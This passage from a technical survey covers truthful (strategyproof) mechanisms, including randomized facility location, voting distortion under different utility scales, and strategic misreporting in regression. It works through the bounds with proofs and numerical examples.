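On a line, lotteries reduce the maximum-cost ratio from 2 to 3/2. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, proved that this advantage disappears as the numbers of dimensions and raters grow. Their basic construction runs as follows:

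1. Half of the raters are at each end of a segment of length 2, so the outcome's expected distance from one end is at least 1.
2. The raters at that end split into equal groups, and each group moves one unit in a direction perpendicular to all earlier moves.
3. Raters whose true ideal is the old position must not gain by reporting the new ones, so the outcome's expected distance from the old position cannot fall. Because the moves are perpendicular, the square of the expected distance from at least one new group is larger by nearly 1.
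4. The raters in that group split in the same way, and so on.

After T rounds, the outcome's expected distance from some group is at least about √T, while some point lies within about √T/2 of every rater, so the ratio approaches 2. The construction needs many raters and dimensions. Hastings and Ivkov cite a lower bound for the plane by Gomes and colleagues (2026) that works out to 1.58, so even in two dimensions a truthful lottery cannot match the 3/2 possible on a line.

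### Networks and circles

Raters' positions may also lie on a network, where distance means the shortest route. If the network is a tree, a suitable version of the median is still truthful and optimal for social cost. A circle is much harder, because a point that moves away from a rater in one direction eventually approaches her from the other side. Schummer and Vohra proved in 2002 that a deterministic truthful rule on a circle must be a dictatorship if every point can win. Its ratio for social cost is n − 1, which occurs when everybody except the dictator is at the same point.

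Random dictatorship does far better on any network. If $o$ is the optimal point and $d$ the distance, its expected social cost is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}d(x_i,x_j)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\big(d(x_i,o)+d(o,x_j)\big)\;=\;\Big(2-\frac2n\Big)\sum_i d(x_i,o).$$

In *On Randomized Strategy-Proof Mechanisms without Payment for Facility Location Games*, Nguyen showed that no truthful lottery has a ratio much below 2 on every network when the facility must go on one of a few permitted sites. If the lottery must also resist coalitions, the ratio grows almost in proportion to n.

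Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, report that a truthful lottery on a circle achieves an approximation ratio of 3/2 for three or more raters. For exactly three raters, they place the best possible ratio between 1.059 and 1.108. Language models wrote the search procedures that found the lottery and the lower bound, and an exact verifier checked both.

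*Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) gives a lottery that achieves a ratio of 3/2 for maximum cost on a circle. The lottery uses left-right-middle when all raters fit on a semicircle and a different random rule when they don't. The paper also shows that on trees, which are easy for social cost, no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio meaningfully below 2 for maximum cost.

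### Two facilities

Suppose a city will open two clinics on a line and each rater uses the nearer one. To minimize the social cost, the planner splits the raters into a left and a right group and puts a clinic at the median of each. If the groups were fixed, no rater could gain by lying about their location, but a rater can change the split by lying.

Suppose one rater is at −1, one is at 1 and the other n − 2 are at 0. The best plan puts one clinic at 0 and the other at −1 or 1, so the raters' distances to their nearest clinic add up to 1. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing −1, the rater at 1 is a distance of 1 from her nearest clinic. If she reports 1.1 instead, leaving her out appears to add 1.1 to the total distance, while leaving out the rater at −1 adds only 1. The planner therefore builds at 0 and 1.1, and her distance falls to 0.1.

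Procaccia and Tennenholtz turned this example into the first lower bound, which approaches 3/2 as n grows. A rule with a ratio below 3/2 must always put one facility very near 0, because so many raters are there. By symmetry, suppose the other facility is not to the right of 0, so the rater at 1 is about 1 away from the nearest facility. Now suppose her true location is 3/2 instead. The lowest possible total distance is still 1. A rater at 1 must not gain by reporting 3/2, so the second facility must now be about 1 or more away from the point 1, which puts it roughly at or beyond 2, or at or to the left of 0. The total distance is at least about 3/2 in both cases. In the first, the rater at 3/2 is at least about 1/2 from the nearest facility and the rater at −1 is about 1 away. In the second, the rater at 3/2 alone is about 3/2 away.

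The true loss is far larger. The simplest truthful rule opens facilities at the leftmost and rightmost reports. Each of the other n − 2 raters is then no further from a facility than the width of her group in the best plan, and that width is at most the optimal social cost. The ratio is therefore at most n − 2. It reaches n − 2 with one rater at −1, n − 2 at 0 and one very far to the right, because the rule places no facility at 0. Lu and co-authors first raised the lower bound to nearly 2 and then, in 2010, to one that grows in proportion to n, according to the 2021 survey by Chan and colleagues. Fotakis and Tzamos finally proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below n − 2, which is 998 for 1,000 raters.

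Lu and co-authors also found a lottery whose ratio is 4 for any number of raters, in any space with a notion of distance. Their Proportional mechanism opens one facility at the location of a uniformly random rater, called the anchor. It opens the second at the location of another rater, drawn with probability proportional to her distance from the anchor. In the example just given, if the anchor is at 0, the rater at distance M is left out with probability 1/(M + 1). Her expected distance from the nearest facility is therefore M/(M + 1), which is below 1 however large M is. With 100 raters and a very large M, the lottery's expected total distance is about 3.9 times the optimum, compared with 98 times when the facilities are at the two extremes.

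The distance weights might seem to invite exaggeration, but they make the lottery truthful. A rater who becomes the anchor by telling the truth has no cost, so consider any other anchor. Let $r$ be her true distance from it, $W$ the sum of the other raters' distances from it, and $A$ the sum of the costs she would have if each of them were drawn, weighted by those distances. Because the anchor is always available to her, $A\le rW$. Her expected cost is $A/(W+r)$ if she is honest. If she reports a point at distance $t$ from her true location and $r'$ from the anchor, it is

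$$\frac{A+r'\min(r,t)}{W+r'} .$$

A larger $r'$ makes the other draws less likely and a facility at her false location more likely. The second effect is always at least as large as the first, because $r'-r$ is at most $t$ and at most $r'$.

The ratio remained 4 until August 2026, when Ma and Peng (2026) reduced it to 11/3 in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. They mixed the Proportional mechanism with another lottery, Global Pair, which draws a pair of raters with probability proportional to the distance between them. Global Pair also has a worst-case ratio of 4, but its worst case occurs in different situations. Let h be a number between 0 and 1 that is near 0 when most of the optimal cost falls on raters who are close to their facility relative to the distance between the two facilities. The Proportional mechanism's ratio is at most 4 − h/2, and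 Global Pair's is at most 3 + h. Running Proportional with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3 cancels h and gives a ratio of at most 11/3. The mixture is truthful in all Euclidean spaces, but not in every space with a notion of distance.

For the line, *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia, 2026) found the best fixed mixture of the same two lotteries, which has a ratio of about 3.519. Ma and Peng also raised the lower bound for lotteries from 1.045 to 1.207 by putting a large block of raters at one point. If a rater in the block must not gain by lying, the outcome after the lie must stay far from that point, which leaves everyone else in the block equally far from the outcome. Much better lotteries may exist, since 1.207 is far below 3.519.

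For maximum cost, a second facility makes much less difference. Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed that the two extremes have a ratio of 2, the best possible for a deterministic truthful rule with three or more raters. They also gave a truthful lottery with a ratio of 5/3. It divides the raters at the centre of their range and takes the width D of the wider side, so that the best possible maximum cost is D/2. It then places the facilities symmetrically from the two ends of the range:

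- at the ends themselves with probability 1/2;
- a distance D inward with probability 1/6;
- a distance D/2 inward with probability 1/3.

The maximum cost is D in the first two cases and D/2 in the third, so it averages 5D/6. The unequal probabilities prevent a rater from gaining by stretching D, with the same kind of balance as the left-right-middle lottery. No truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3/2.

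### Three or more facilities, or one already in place

With three or more facilities, no deterministic truthful rule that treats raters alike has a finite ratio for social cost. Jia reports that Fotakis and Tzamos proved this even for a line with only one more rater than facilities. Lotteries can achieve finite ratios, but for years the known ratios grew with n.

In August 2026, two groups found the first constant ratios for three facilities. Jia's lottery draws three raters with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between them, and has a ratio of 6. With raters at 0, 1, 4 and 7, for example, the three at 0, 4 and 7 have a weight of 4 × 3 = 12 out of 30. The expected social cost is 1.6, against an optimum of 1. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) presents a similar lottery that draws the first rater uniformly and has a ratio of 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6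 discovered this lottery and proved the results. Raters can manipulate both lotteries once there are four facilities. An older truthful lottery by Fotakis and Tzamos works for any number of facilities, but guarantees only a ratio of n.

A planner may instead have to add a facility to one that already exists. Qin, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility*, fix one facility at 0 and let the rule place a second. Raters can still manipulate a rule that picks the optimum. With raters at −3 and 4, building at 4 minimizes the maximum cost and leaves the first rater with a cost of 3. If she reports −5, the new facility goes there, and her cost falls to 2.

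The best deterministic ratio for maximum cost is again 2. For social cost, Qin and colleagues give a deterministic rule with a ratio of n, but the lower bound is only 1.5, so it isn't clear that the loss must grow with n. A lottery from earlier work has a ratio of 6. Qin and colleagues also propose comparing how much each plan reduces the cost from its level with the existing facility alone. With raters at 1 and 2, the maximum cost is 2 before the new facility opens, 1/2 under the best plan and 1 under their rule. The rule's cost is twice the optimum, but it achieves two thirds of the possible reduction. Under this measure, the best reduction is never more than 1.5 times what their rule achieves.

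### Predictions of the best outcome

A designer may have a prediction, perhaps from past data, of where the best outcome lies. Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022) studied truthful mechanisms that use the prediction without relying on it completely. A mechanism's consistency is its approximation ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and its robustness is its worst approximation ratio over all possible predictions.

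For maximum cost on a line, Moulin's rule with all n − 1 phantoms at the prediction picks the predicted point unless every report lies on the same side of it, in which case it picks the nearest report. Its consistency is 1 and its robustness is 2, which is also the best deterministic ratio without a prediction, so using the prediction does not worsen the worst-case guarantee. In the plane, applying the rule in each dimension also gives a consistency of 1, but the robustness is 1 + √2, about 2.41. This is because the outcome may be at a corner of the box around the raters, up to √2 times the optimal radius from the centre of the smallest circle that contains them, and a rater may be on the opposite side of that circle.

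For social cost in the plane, the designer adds cn copies of the prediction to the n reports and takes the coordinate-wise median of them all. The number c, at least 0 and below 1, expresses confidence in the prediction. The guarantees are

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sqrt{2c^2+2}}{1+c},\qquad \text{robustness}=\frac{\sqrt{2c^2+2}}{1-c}.$$

At c = 0 both equal √2, the ratio without a prediction. At c = 1/2 the consistency is 1.05 and the robustness 3.16.

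For example, suppose c = 1/2 and there are 200 raters, with 150 at (0, 1), 25 at (1/3, 0) and 25 at (−1/3, 0), and the rule is given the wrong prediction (0, 0). On the second coordinate, the 100 copies of the prediction and the 50 raters at 0 balance the 150 raters at 1. If the rule breaks the tie downward, it picks (0, 0), and the social cost is 167, compared with 53 at the best point, (0, 1), where three quarters of the raters are. Judged by the two guarantees alone, c = 1/2 beats ignoring the prediction on average only if the prediction is right at least 83% of the time, although a near miss does less harm than this calculation assumes.

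The copies preserve truthfulness only if the prediction doesn't depend on the current reports. If the designer computes the prediction from those reports, a rater can shift the copies by changing her own report.

Gravin and Jia extended the rule for social cost to any number of dimensions, with guarantees about 10% worse than in the plane. Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024) instead assume that the designer has advice about each rater's location. Their guarantees relied on the old √d bound for the coordinate-wise median, so Gravin and Jia's constant bound improves them too.

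## How much can a lottery recover when people rank separate options?

In the settings so far, distance restricted which preferences a rater could have, but a rater may rank separate options, such as election candidates or rival drafts of a policy, in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic truthful rule for three or more such options must either be a dictatorship or exclude some options in advance. Lotteries allow more truthful rules, and Gibbard worked out exactly which ones in 1977.

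### Which lotteries are truthful

*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) builds on Gibbard's result that a lottery using only rankings is truthful exactly when it is a mixture of truthful unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule uses only one fixed rater's ballot, and a duple rule lets only two fixed options win. Truthful means that no rater can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities lie behind it.

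A unilateral rule can toss a coin between the rater's top two options, so it need not be a dictatorship. She can't gain by misreporting her preferences, because swapping those two on her ballot changes nothing, and moving another option into the top two replaces one she likes more. A majority vote between two fixed options is a duple rule. Only a rater's order of those two options affects the result, so she has no reason to misstate it.

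If a truthful lottery must also treat all raters alike and all options alike, it has to be a mixture of two simpler procedures, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen take from work by Barberà:

- draw a rater uniformly and pick her first, second or later choice with fixed probabilities that never increase down the ballot;
- draw two options uniformly and choose between them, so that an option's chance never falls when more raters prefer it.

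A designer can make any truthful lottery treat all raters equally and all options equally by randomly shuffling their names first. This does not weaken the lottery's worst-case guarantee.

The first procedure includes lottery versions of familiar voting rules. The Borda count gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0. Raters can manipulate the usual version, in which the highest total wins. If each option instead wins with probability proportional to its total, the rule is equivalent to drawing a rater at random and picking her k-th choice with probability proportional to m − k, so the rule is truthful.

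In 2010 Procaccia used Gibbard's theorem to study how closely truthful lotteries can approximate standard voting rules. He measured the winner's expected score as a fraction of the highest score, which requires no utilities. The guarantee depends heavily on the rule. For the Borda count, even choosing an option uniformly at random achieves at least half the highest score in expectation, because the average score is half the maximum possible. With ten options, the Borda lottery achieves at least 0.556. If the score is the number of first places, random dictatorship guarantees 2/(√m + 1) with m options, which is 0.18 when m is 100. The worst case for 100 options occurs when one has a tenth of the first places and the other 99 share the rest equally.

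### Putting utilities on a common scale

A score is only a proxy for what raters care about. Measuring welfare requires utilities, which have no natural unit. Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, shows how much welfare a lottery can lose without a common scale. Suppose m raters rank m options, and each option comes first on one ballot. One rater cares enormously about her favourite, while the others barely care at all. She cannot be identified from the rankings. Some option wins with probability at most 1/m, and if that option is her favourite, the lottery achieves little more than 1/m of the possible welfare, which is as well as one can do by picking an option at random without looking at any ballot.

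Researchers therefore rescale each rater's utilities, usually in one of two ways. Unit-range utilities give a rater's least preferred option 0 and her favourite 1. Unit-sum utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The choice of scaling can change which option is best. Suppose two raters value only a, while three value b and c equally and a not at all. With unit-range utilities, b has a welfare of 3 and a has 2. With unit-sum utilities, the three raters give b 1/2 each, so b has a welfare of 1.5 and a, which still has 2, is the best option.

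Both scales are conventions rather than facts about people. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede that adding up rescaled utilities is arguably ad hoc, but point out that range voting does the same. In range voting, each rater scores every option from 0 to 1, and the option with the highest total wins. If the ballots are honest and properly scaled, this method always picks the best option, but raters can gain by exaggerating.

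### Many options

Under unit-range utilities, random dictatorship does badly when raters have different favourites but share a second choice. Suppose m − 1 raters each have a different favourite, and all of them like option z almost as much. The welfare of z is nearly m − 1 and that of each favourite is about 1, so random dictatorship achieves roughly 1/(m − 1) of the optimum. Drawing from a random rater's top two would pick z half the time. But z could instead be everyone's tenth choice, and a ranking does not show how many options a rater values highly.

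Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen hedge against this uncertainty with a lottery. With probability 3/4, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws a rater and picks one of her top √m options at random, rounding √m down. They prove that the lottery's welfare fraction is at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$. The proof can treat every utility as close to 0 or 1, because the worst cases have that form.

1. If at most about $2n/m^{1/4}$ raters like z, the uniform draw is good enough. Every rater likes at least one option, so a random option has an average welfare of at least n/m.
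2. If raters like at least $m^{1/4}/2$ options each on average, a random option has a higher average welfare, and the uniform draw is again good enough.
3. Otherwise many raters like z, and few raters like more than √m options, since such raters would push up the average. So at least about $1.48\,n/m^{1/4}$ raters have z among their top √m, and the second draw finds it often enough.

No truthful ranking lottery can guarantee more than $5\,m^{-2/3}$ once there are at least 20 options and enough raters. The proof hides the best option below others that are almost as good in the eyes of the same few raters. A version with 1,000 options needs 1,110 raters:

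- 999 raters each like a single option, a different one for each rater, and rank z last;
- 111 raters like z, but each of them likes nine other options slightly more, and no two of them share any of the nine.

Option z has a welfare of about 111, and every other option has a welfare of about 2. A lottery that draws a rater has a 10% chance of drawing one who likes z. It can then pick z with probability at most 1/10, because z is her tenth choice and the lottery cannot favour it over the nine above it. So z wins at most 1% of the time. A lottery that draws two options does worse, since z is one of the two only 0.2% of the time. The expected welfare is therefore at most 0.01 × 111 + 0.99 × 2 = 3.09, which is 2.8% of the optimum.

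Lee found a lottery whose guarantee falls at the same rate as this ceiling, $m^{-2/3}$, if there are at least as many raters as options. The lottery draws a rater, then picks her favourite with probability 1/2 and otherwise one of her top $m^{1/3}$ options at random. In the example, it picks z 0.5% of the time and achieves 2.3% of the optimum, while random dictatorship achieves 1.8%.

Lee's result settles the growth rate, but with 1,000 options it barely improves on the earlier lottery. The final inequality of Lee's proof gives a guarantee of 0.23%, against 0.21% for the lottery of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen. The best guarantee from a truthful lottery at this size could be anywhere between 0.23% and 2.8%.

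### Three options, and rules that read intensities

Guarantees are much higher with three options. With many raters, random dictatorship has a unit-range welfare fraction of about 1/2. In its worst case, half the raters rank a first, half rank b first, and all of them like z almost as much as their favourite. Picking at random from a random rater's top two options achieves 3/4 in that case, but only 1/2 when everyone likes only a.

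Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mix the two in nearly equal parts and get a guarantee of 0.610, within 0.001 of the best possible for a lottery that uses one random rater's ranking. Adding a 5.7% chance of a majority vote between two random options raises the guarantee to 0.616. No truthful lottery that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 0.641.

A lottery that also reads how strongly raters feel can pass that limit. Feige and Tennenholtz designed one that draws a rater and asks for the utility α of her second choice, on the scale from 0 to 1. It then picks her

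- first choice with probability $(4-\alpha^2)/6$;
- second choice with probability $(1+2\alpha)/6$;
- third choice with probability $(1-\alpha)^2/6$.

If her true utility for the second choice is v, her expected utility is $\big(4-\alpha^2+v(1+2\alpha)\big)/6$. This is highest when her reported value α equals v, so she reports honestly. Raising α makes her second choice more likely and both her first and third less likely. Combined with a 29% chance of random dictatorship, this lottery guarantees an approximation ratio of 0.660.

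Whether intensities help much when there are many options is an open question. A lottery that reads the utilities of only one random rater is still subject to the $m^{-2/3}$ ceiling. For rules that use everybody's intensities there is no counterpart to Gibbard's theorem, and the general ceiling that Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove is only 0.94. Their argument uses three raters with these utilities:

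| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Option a is best, with a welfare of 2.3 against 2 for option b. To achieve 94% of 2.3, a rule must pick option a at least 54% of the time, which gives rater 1 an expected utility of at most 0.838. If she claims that option a is almost worthless to her, option b appears best, with a reported welfare of 2 against about 1.6. The rule must now achieve 94% of 2 in reported welfare, and every lottery that does so gives her a true expected utility of at least 0.88. She gains by lying, so the rule is not truthful.

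If raters may be indifferent between options, a much lower ceiling holds, of order log log m / log m. This ceiling falls to zero very slowly as m grows, and the proof needs vastly more options than raters. For ordinary numbers of options, the best possible guarantee could lie almost anywhere between the tiny guarantees of the known lotteries and 0.94.

### Separating the two losses

Comparing truthful ranking lotteries with the best ranking rules for honest raters separates the cost of truthfulness from the cost of not knowing intensities.

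Sometimes the whole loss comes from not knowing how strongly raters prefer one option to another. Let three raters rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The ballots treat the options symmetrically, so a rule that does the same must pick each with probability 1/3. Suppose each rater values her favourite at 1 and the other options at about 0, except that rater 3 values a at almost 1. The welfare of a is then about 2 and that of b and c about 1 each, so the rule achieves about two thirds of the optimum. This argument doesn't involve incentives. With three raters and three options, a majority vote between two randomly chosen options is truthful and always achieves at least two thirds of the optimum, so requiring truthfulness causes no further loss.

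*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) shows how fast the loss grows with the number of options, m, when raters are honest. Its rule uses a lottery over committees of √m options. The lottery must be stable, meaning that for every option z, fewer than n/√m of the n raters on average prefer z to every member of the committee drawn. Such a lottery always exists. Half of the time, the rule draws a committee from this lottery and picks one of its members at random. Otherwise, it picks one of all m options at random.

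Let W be the welfare of the best option, z. A rater who does not prefer z to the whole committee gets at least as much utility from one of its members as from z. The remaining raters lose at most 1 each, and less than n/√m in total. The members' combined welfare therefore averages more than W − n/√m, so the welfare of a randomly chosen member averages more than W/√m − n/m. A random option has an average welfare of at least n/m, which offsets the subtracted n/m. The whole rule's expected welfare is at least W/(2√m), so its distortion, W divided by that expected welfare, is at most 2√m. This bound holds for both unit-range and unit-sum utilities.

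No ranking rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With unit-range utilities, suppose n raters have different favourites and fall into √n equal groups, each with its own shared second choice. One group likes its second choice as much as its favourites, and everyone else likes only their favourite. That group's second choice has a welfare of √n, and every other option has at most 1. The rankings are the same whichever group it is, so the rule may pick the best option with a probability of only 1/√n.

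| Utilities | Distortion of the best ranking rule, honest raters | Distortion of the best truthful ranking lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-range | of order √m | of order $m^{2/3}$ |
| Unit-sum | of order √m | of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ |

Under unit-range utilities, requiring truthfulness multiplies the loss by a factor of order $m^{1/6}$. Ignoring constants, this is 3.2 for 1,000 options and 10 for a million. Because of the constants, the known bounds don't prove that truthfulness lowers the best achievable guarantee for 1,000 options. The rule of Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues guarantees 1/63, or 1.6%, of the optimal welfare in that case, which is less than the 2.8% ceiling for truthful lotteries.

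Under unit-sum utilities, the additional loss is smaller still. Boutilier and co-authors proposed a lottery that, with probability 1/2, picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it uses harmonic scores, in which an option gets 1/k points from each rater who ranks it k-th. Each option then wins with probability proportional to its total score. Both parts are equivalent to drawing a rater at random and picking an option from her ballot, with probabilities that never increase down the ranking. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues report that Bhaskar and co-authors noticed that this lottery is truthful and proved that no truthful ranking rule has a better growth rate.

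The guarantee follows from the fact that each rater's utilities sum to 1. A rater who ranks z k-th values k options, including z itself, at least as much as z, so her utility for z is at most 1/k. The welfare of z is therefore at most its harmonic score h. The scores of all the options add up to $nH_m$, where $H_m = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$.

- If h is at least $n\sqrt{H_m/m}$, the lottery picks z with probability at least $h/(2nH_m) \ge 1/(2\sqrt{mH_m})$.
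- If h is smaller, the welfare of z is below $n\sqrt{H_m/m}$. The uniform draw contributes at least n/(2m), which is again at least a fraction $1/(2\sqrt{mH_m})$ of it.

The distortion is at most $2\sqrt{mH_m}$, or 173 for 1,000 options, compared with 63 for the stable lottery.

The same property explains why requiring truthfulness increases distortion less under unit-sum utilities. In the example with 1,000 options, 111 raters ranked z tenth and still gave it a utility of almost 1. Under unit-sum utilities, each of them could give it at most 1/10, so a lottery that rarely picks a rater's tenth-ranked option loses little. The harmonic lottery is a good choice for a designer who is unsure which scale is appropriate, because its distortion under unit-range utilities is of order $m^{2/3}\log^{1/3} m$, only slightly worse than the best truthful rate.

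Real decisions often involve only a handful of options, and growth rates are not very informative for such small numbers. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed unit-sum distortions for two to five options. They proved that a ranking rule always does worst when each rater likes some number of her top options equally and the rest not at all. This leaves few enough kinds of rater for a computer to search for the worst combination. In their results, a scoring lottery picks each option with probability proportional to its points, and is truthful. A deterministic scoring rule picks the option with the most points.

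| Options | Any ranking lottery, at least | Best scoring lottery (truthful) | Random dictatorship | Best deterministic scoring rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.522 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.835 | 1.870 | 2.155 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.092 | 2.188 | 3.000 | 8.333 |
| 5 | 2.303 | 2.474 | 4.000 | 11.418 |

With five options, requiring the lottery to be truthful raises the distortion by at most 7%, from 2.303 to 2.474. The best of the scoring lotteries draws a rater at random and picks her first choice 66% of the time, her second 21%, her third 9% and her fourth 4%. Most of the loss comes from not knowing how strongly raters prefer each option, and a survey that asked them could reduce it only if they answered honestly.

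In this setting, ruling out randomness increases distortion far more than requiring truthfulness does. The best deterministic scoring rule has more than four times the distortion of the truthful lottery, and raters can also manipulate it when there are three or more options. But this comparison is based on expected welfare. A designer making a single important decision may not accept a procedure that picks somebody's fourth choice one time in 28, even if it does well on average.

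### Costs as distances in an unknown space

The guarantees are much better if we assume that each rater's dissatisfaction with an option equals her distance from it. The rule uses only rankings, not the positions of raters or options. Its metric distortion is the worst ratio, over all positions that fit the rankings, of the expected total distance from raters to the chosen option to the smallest total distance for any option. This ratio can stay bounded for any number of options because, if a rater prefers b to a, her distance from a is at least half the distance between a and b. If many raters prefer b, the total distance to a cannot be close to zero.

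Suppose half of the raters prefer a, half prefer b, and a deterministic rule picks b. The options may be 2 units apart, with the raters who prefer a located at a and the others midway between a and b. The average distance to the raters is then 3/2 for b and 1/2 for a, so the ratio is 3. A lottery must pick at least one option with probability 1/2 or more, so its ratio is at least (3 + 1)/2 = 2 when the raters' positions are unfavourable. Some deterministic rules achieve 3, according to *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026), which credits Gkatzelis and co-authors with the first.

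Random dictatorship has a metric distortion of 3 − 2/n, as Anshelevich and Postl showed. Let z be the best option, $d_i$ rater i's distance from it and $c_j$ rater j's favourite. Going from i to $c_j$ by way of z and j gives

$$d(i,c_j)\;\le\; d_i + d_j + d(j,c_j)\;\le\; d_i+2d_j ,$$

because j is at least as close to her favourite as to z. When i and j are the same rater, the distance is at most $d_j$. Averaging over the drawn rater j and adding up over all i gives at most 3 − 2/n times the optimal cost. The guarantee was 2 − 2/n when raters' own positions could be chosen, and it is weaker here because a rater's favourite option may be some way from her. It is exact: put n − 1 raters at a and one midway between a and b, very slightly nearer b. With the options 2 units apart, a costs 1 and b costs 2n − 1, and the lottery picks b with probability 1/n.

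No truthful lottery can improve on this. *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (Munagala and Wang, 2019) reports that truthful lotteries cannot achieve a ratio below 3 in general, and for rules that use only rankings, Gibbard's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose there are at least three options and every rater is located exactly at a. The optimal cost is 0, so a finite ratio requires a to win with certainty. A duple rule cannot pick a when a is not one of its two options, so the mixture cannot contain any duple rules. A unilateral rule picks a with certainty for every a only if it always picks its rater's favourite. The lottery must therefore be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances for different raters. At least one rater has a chance of 1/n or more, and putting her midway in the previous example gives a ratio of at least 3 − 2/n.

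For years, no known lottery had a ratio below 3 in general, even with honest raters. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, achieved 2.753 by mixing two rules. The first, maximal lotteries, dates from the 1960s. It is based on a game in which two players each name an option, and each player's score is the share of raters who prefer her option to the other player's. The rule picks each option with the probability that an optimal player would name it. The second rule, as *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes it, draws a random rater and picks her favourite among the options that pass a test based on pairwise votes.

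Later work reduced the figure to 2.5, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) reduced it to 2.1441. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the best current guarantee is 2.1248, by Cai and co-authors. No ranking rule can guarantee a figure below 2.1126.

In this model, the separate losses from missing information and from requiring truthfulness are known almost exactly. Missing information alone gives an approximation ratio of about 2.12. Requiring truthfulness as well raises it to 3 when there are many raters, an increase of roughly 41%.

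The advantage of the newer rules also depends on having full rankings. If a rule uses only the share of raters who prefer each option to each other option, its best possible distortion is 3, even when everyone is honest. Shares for every ordering of three options would reduce it to 7/3. If the rule uses only the majority winner of each pair, the best possible distortion is 4. A designer who records only pairwise shares therefore can't guarantee lower distortion than random dictatorship does with many raters, although random dictatorship needs only one rater's favourite.

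### When the options' positions are known

Sometimes the rule knows where the options are, as with a few possible sites for a library on a street. Knowing the locations rules out many rankings, so Gibbard's theorem no longer applies and better truthful rules become possible. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) studies this problem when raters can be anywhere but only the listed options can win.

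On a line, the median no longer minimizes the social cost. Suppose slightly more than half of the raters are just to the right of the midpoint between two options, and the rest are at the left option. The median rater then votes for the option on the right, whose social cost is about three times that of the option on the left. Feldman and colleagues prove that 3 is the best ratio for a deterministic truthful rule on a line, and that the median vote achieves it.

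The spike mechanism is a lottery with an approximation ratio of 2, the best possible. Each rater votes for her favourite option. The mechanism orders the votes from left to right and picks one position at random, with fixed probabilities that are highest in the middle and fall towards both ends.

An example with two options shows why the probabilities need this shape. A fraction x of the raters are midway between a and b and vote for b, and the rest are at a. The cost of b is (2 − x)/x times that of a, so to keep the ratio at or below 2, b can win with probability at most x/(2(1 − x)). For x = 1/4 this limit is 1/6. Random dictatorship gives b a probability of 1/4, which is too high, and has a ratio of 2.5. The median vote never picks b at x = 1/4 but always picks it once x passes 1/2, where the limit is still close to 1/2. The spike mechanism gives the middle enough extra weight to protect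 a clear majority, but not so much that a few votes decide the outcome when the split is nearly even.

Feldman and colleagues also measured separately the loss from requiring truthfulness and the loss from using only rankings. On a line, a truthful lottery cannot guarantee a ratio below 2, even if it collects raters' exact positions. A lottery that uses only rankings cannot do so either, even if raters are honest. The spike mechanism achieves 2 although it is truthful and uses only raters' favourites, so imposing both restrictions makes the best guaranteed ratio no worse than imposing either one alone. With two options, this is because a truthful lottery cannot use exact positions. If it treated two positions on the same side of the midpoint differently, every rater on that side would report whichever position gave her preferred option the better chance.

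In the plane, requiring truthfulness does worsen the best achievable ratio. Feldman and colleagues prove that any truthful ranking lottery has a ratio of at least 7/3, about 2.33, even if it knows where the options are. The rule that achieves 2.1248 with honest raters works in every space, including the plane, without knowing any positions. The best upper bound Feldman and colleagues give for truthful lotteries in the plane is 3, which random dictatorship achieves.

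## What must a truthful method of learning from human labels give up?

How much a method of learning from labels loses by being truthful depends mainly on what raters want from the trained model. If each rater only wants the model to predict her own label well, the loss depends on the number of coefficients in the model, not the number of raters. If each rater cares about everything the model does, a truthful method may deliver as little as 1/n of the possible welfare.

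### Regression with one label per rater

Suppose each rater has publicly known features, such as the size and location of the shop she manages, and a private label, such as the demand she expects. A linear model with d coefficients, including any intercept, predicts the labels from the features. Each rater wants the prediction for her own shop to be as close as possible to her true label.

Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, gives her a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters are at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first four have label 0 while the last has label 5. The least-squares line predicts 3 for the last rater. If she reports 8.33 instead of 5, the prediction rises to 5, her true label. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* cites a laboratory study by Perote and co-authors (2015), in which participants misreported more under least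 squares than under a truthful line-fitting method.

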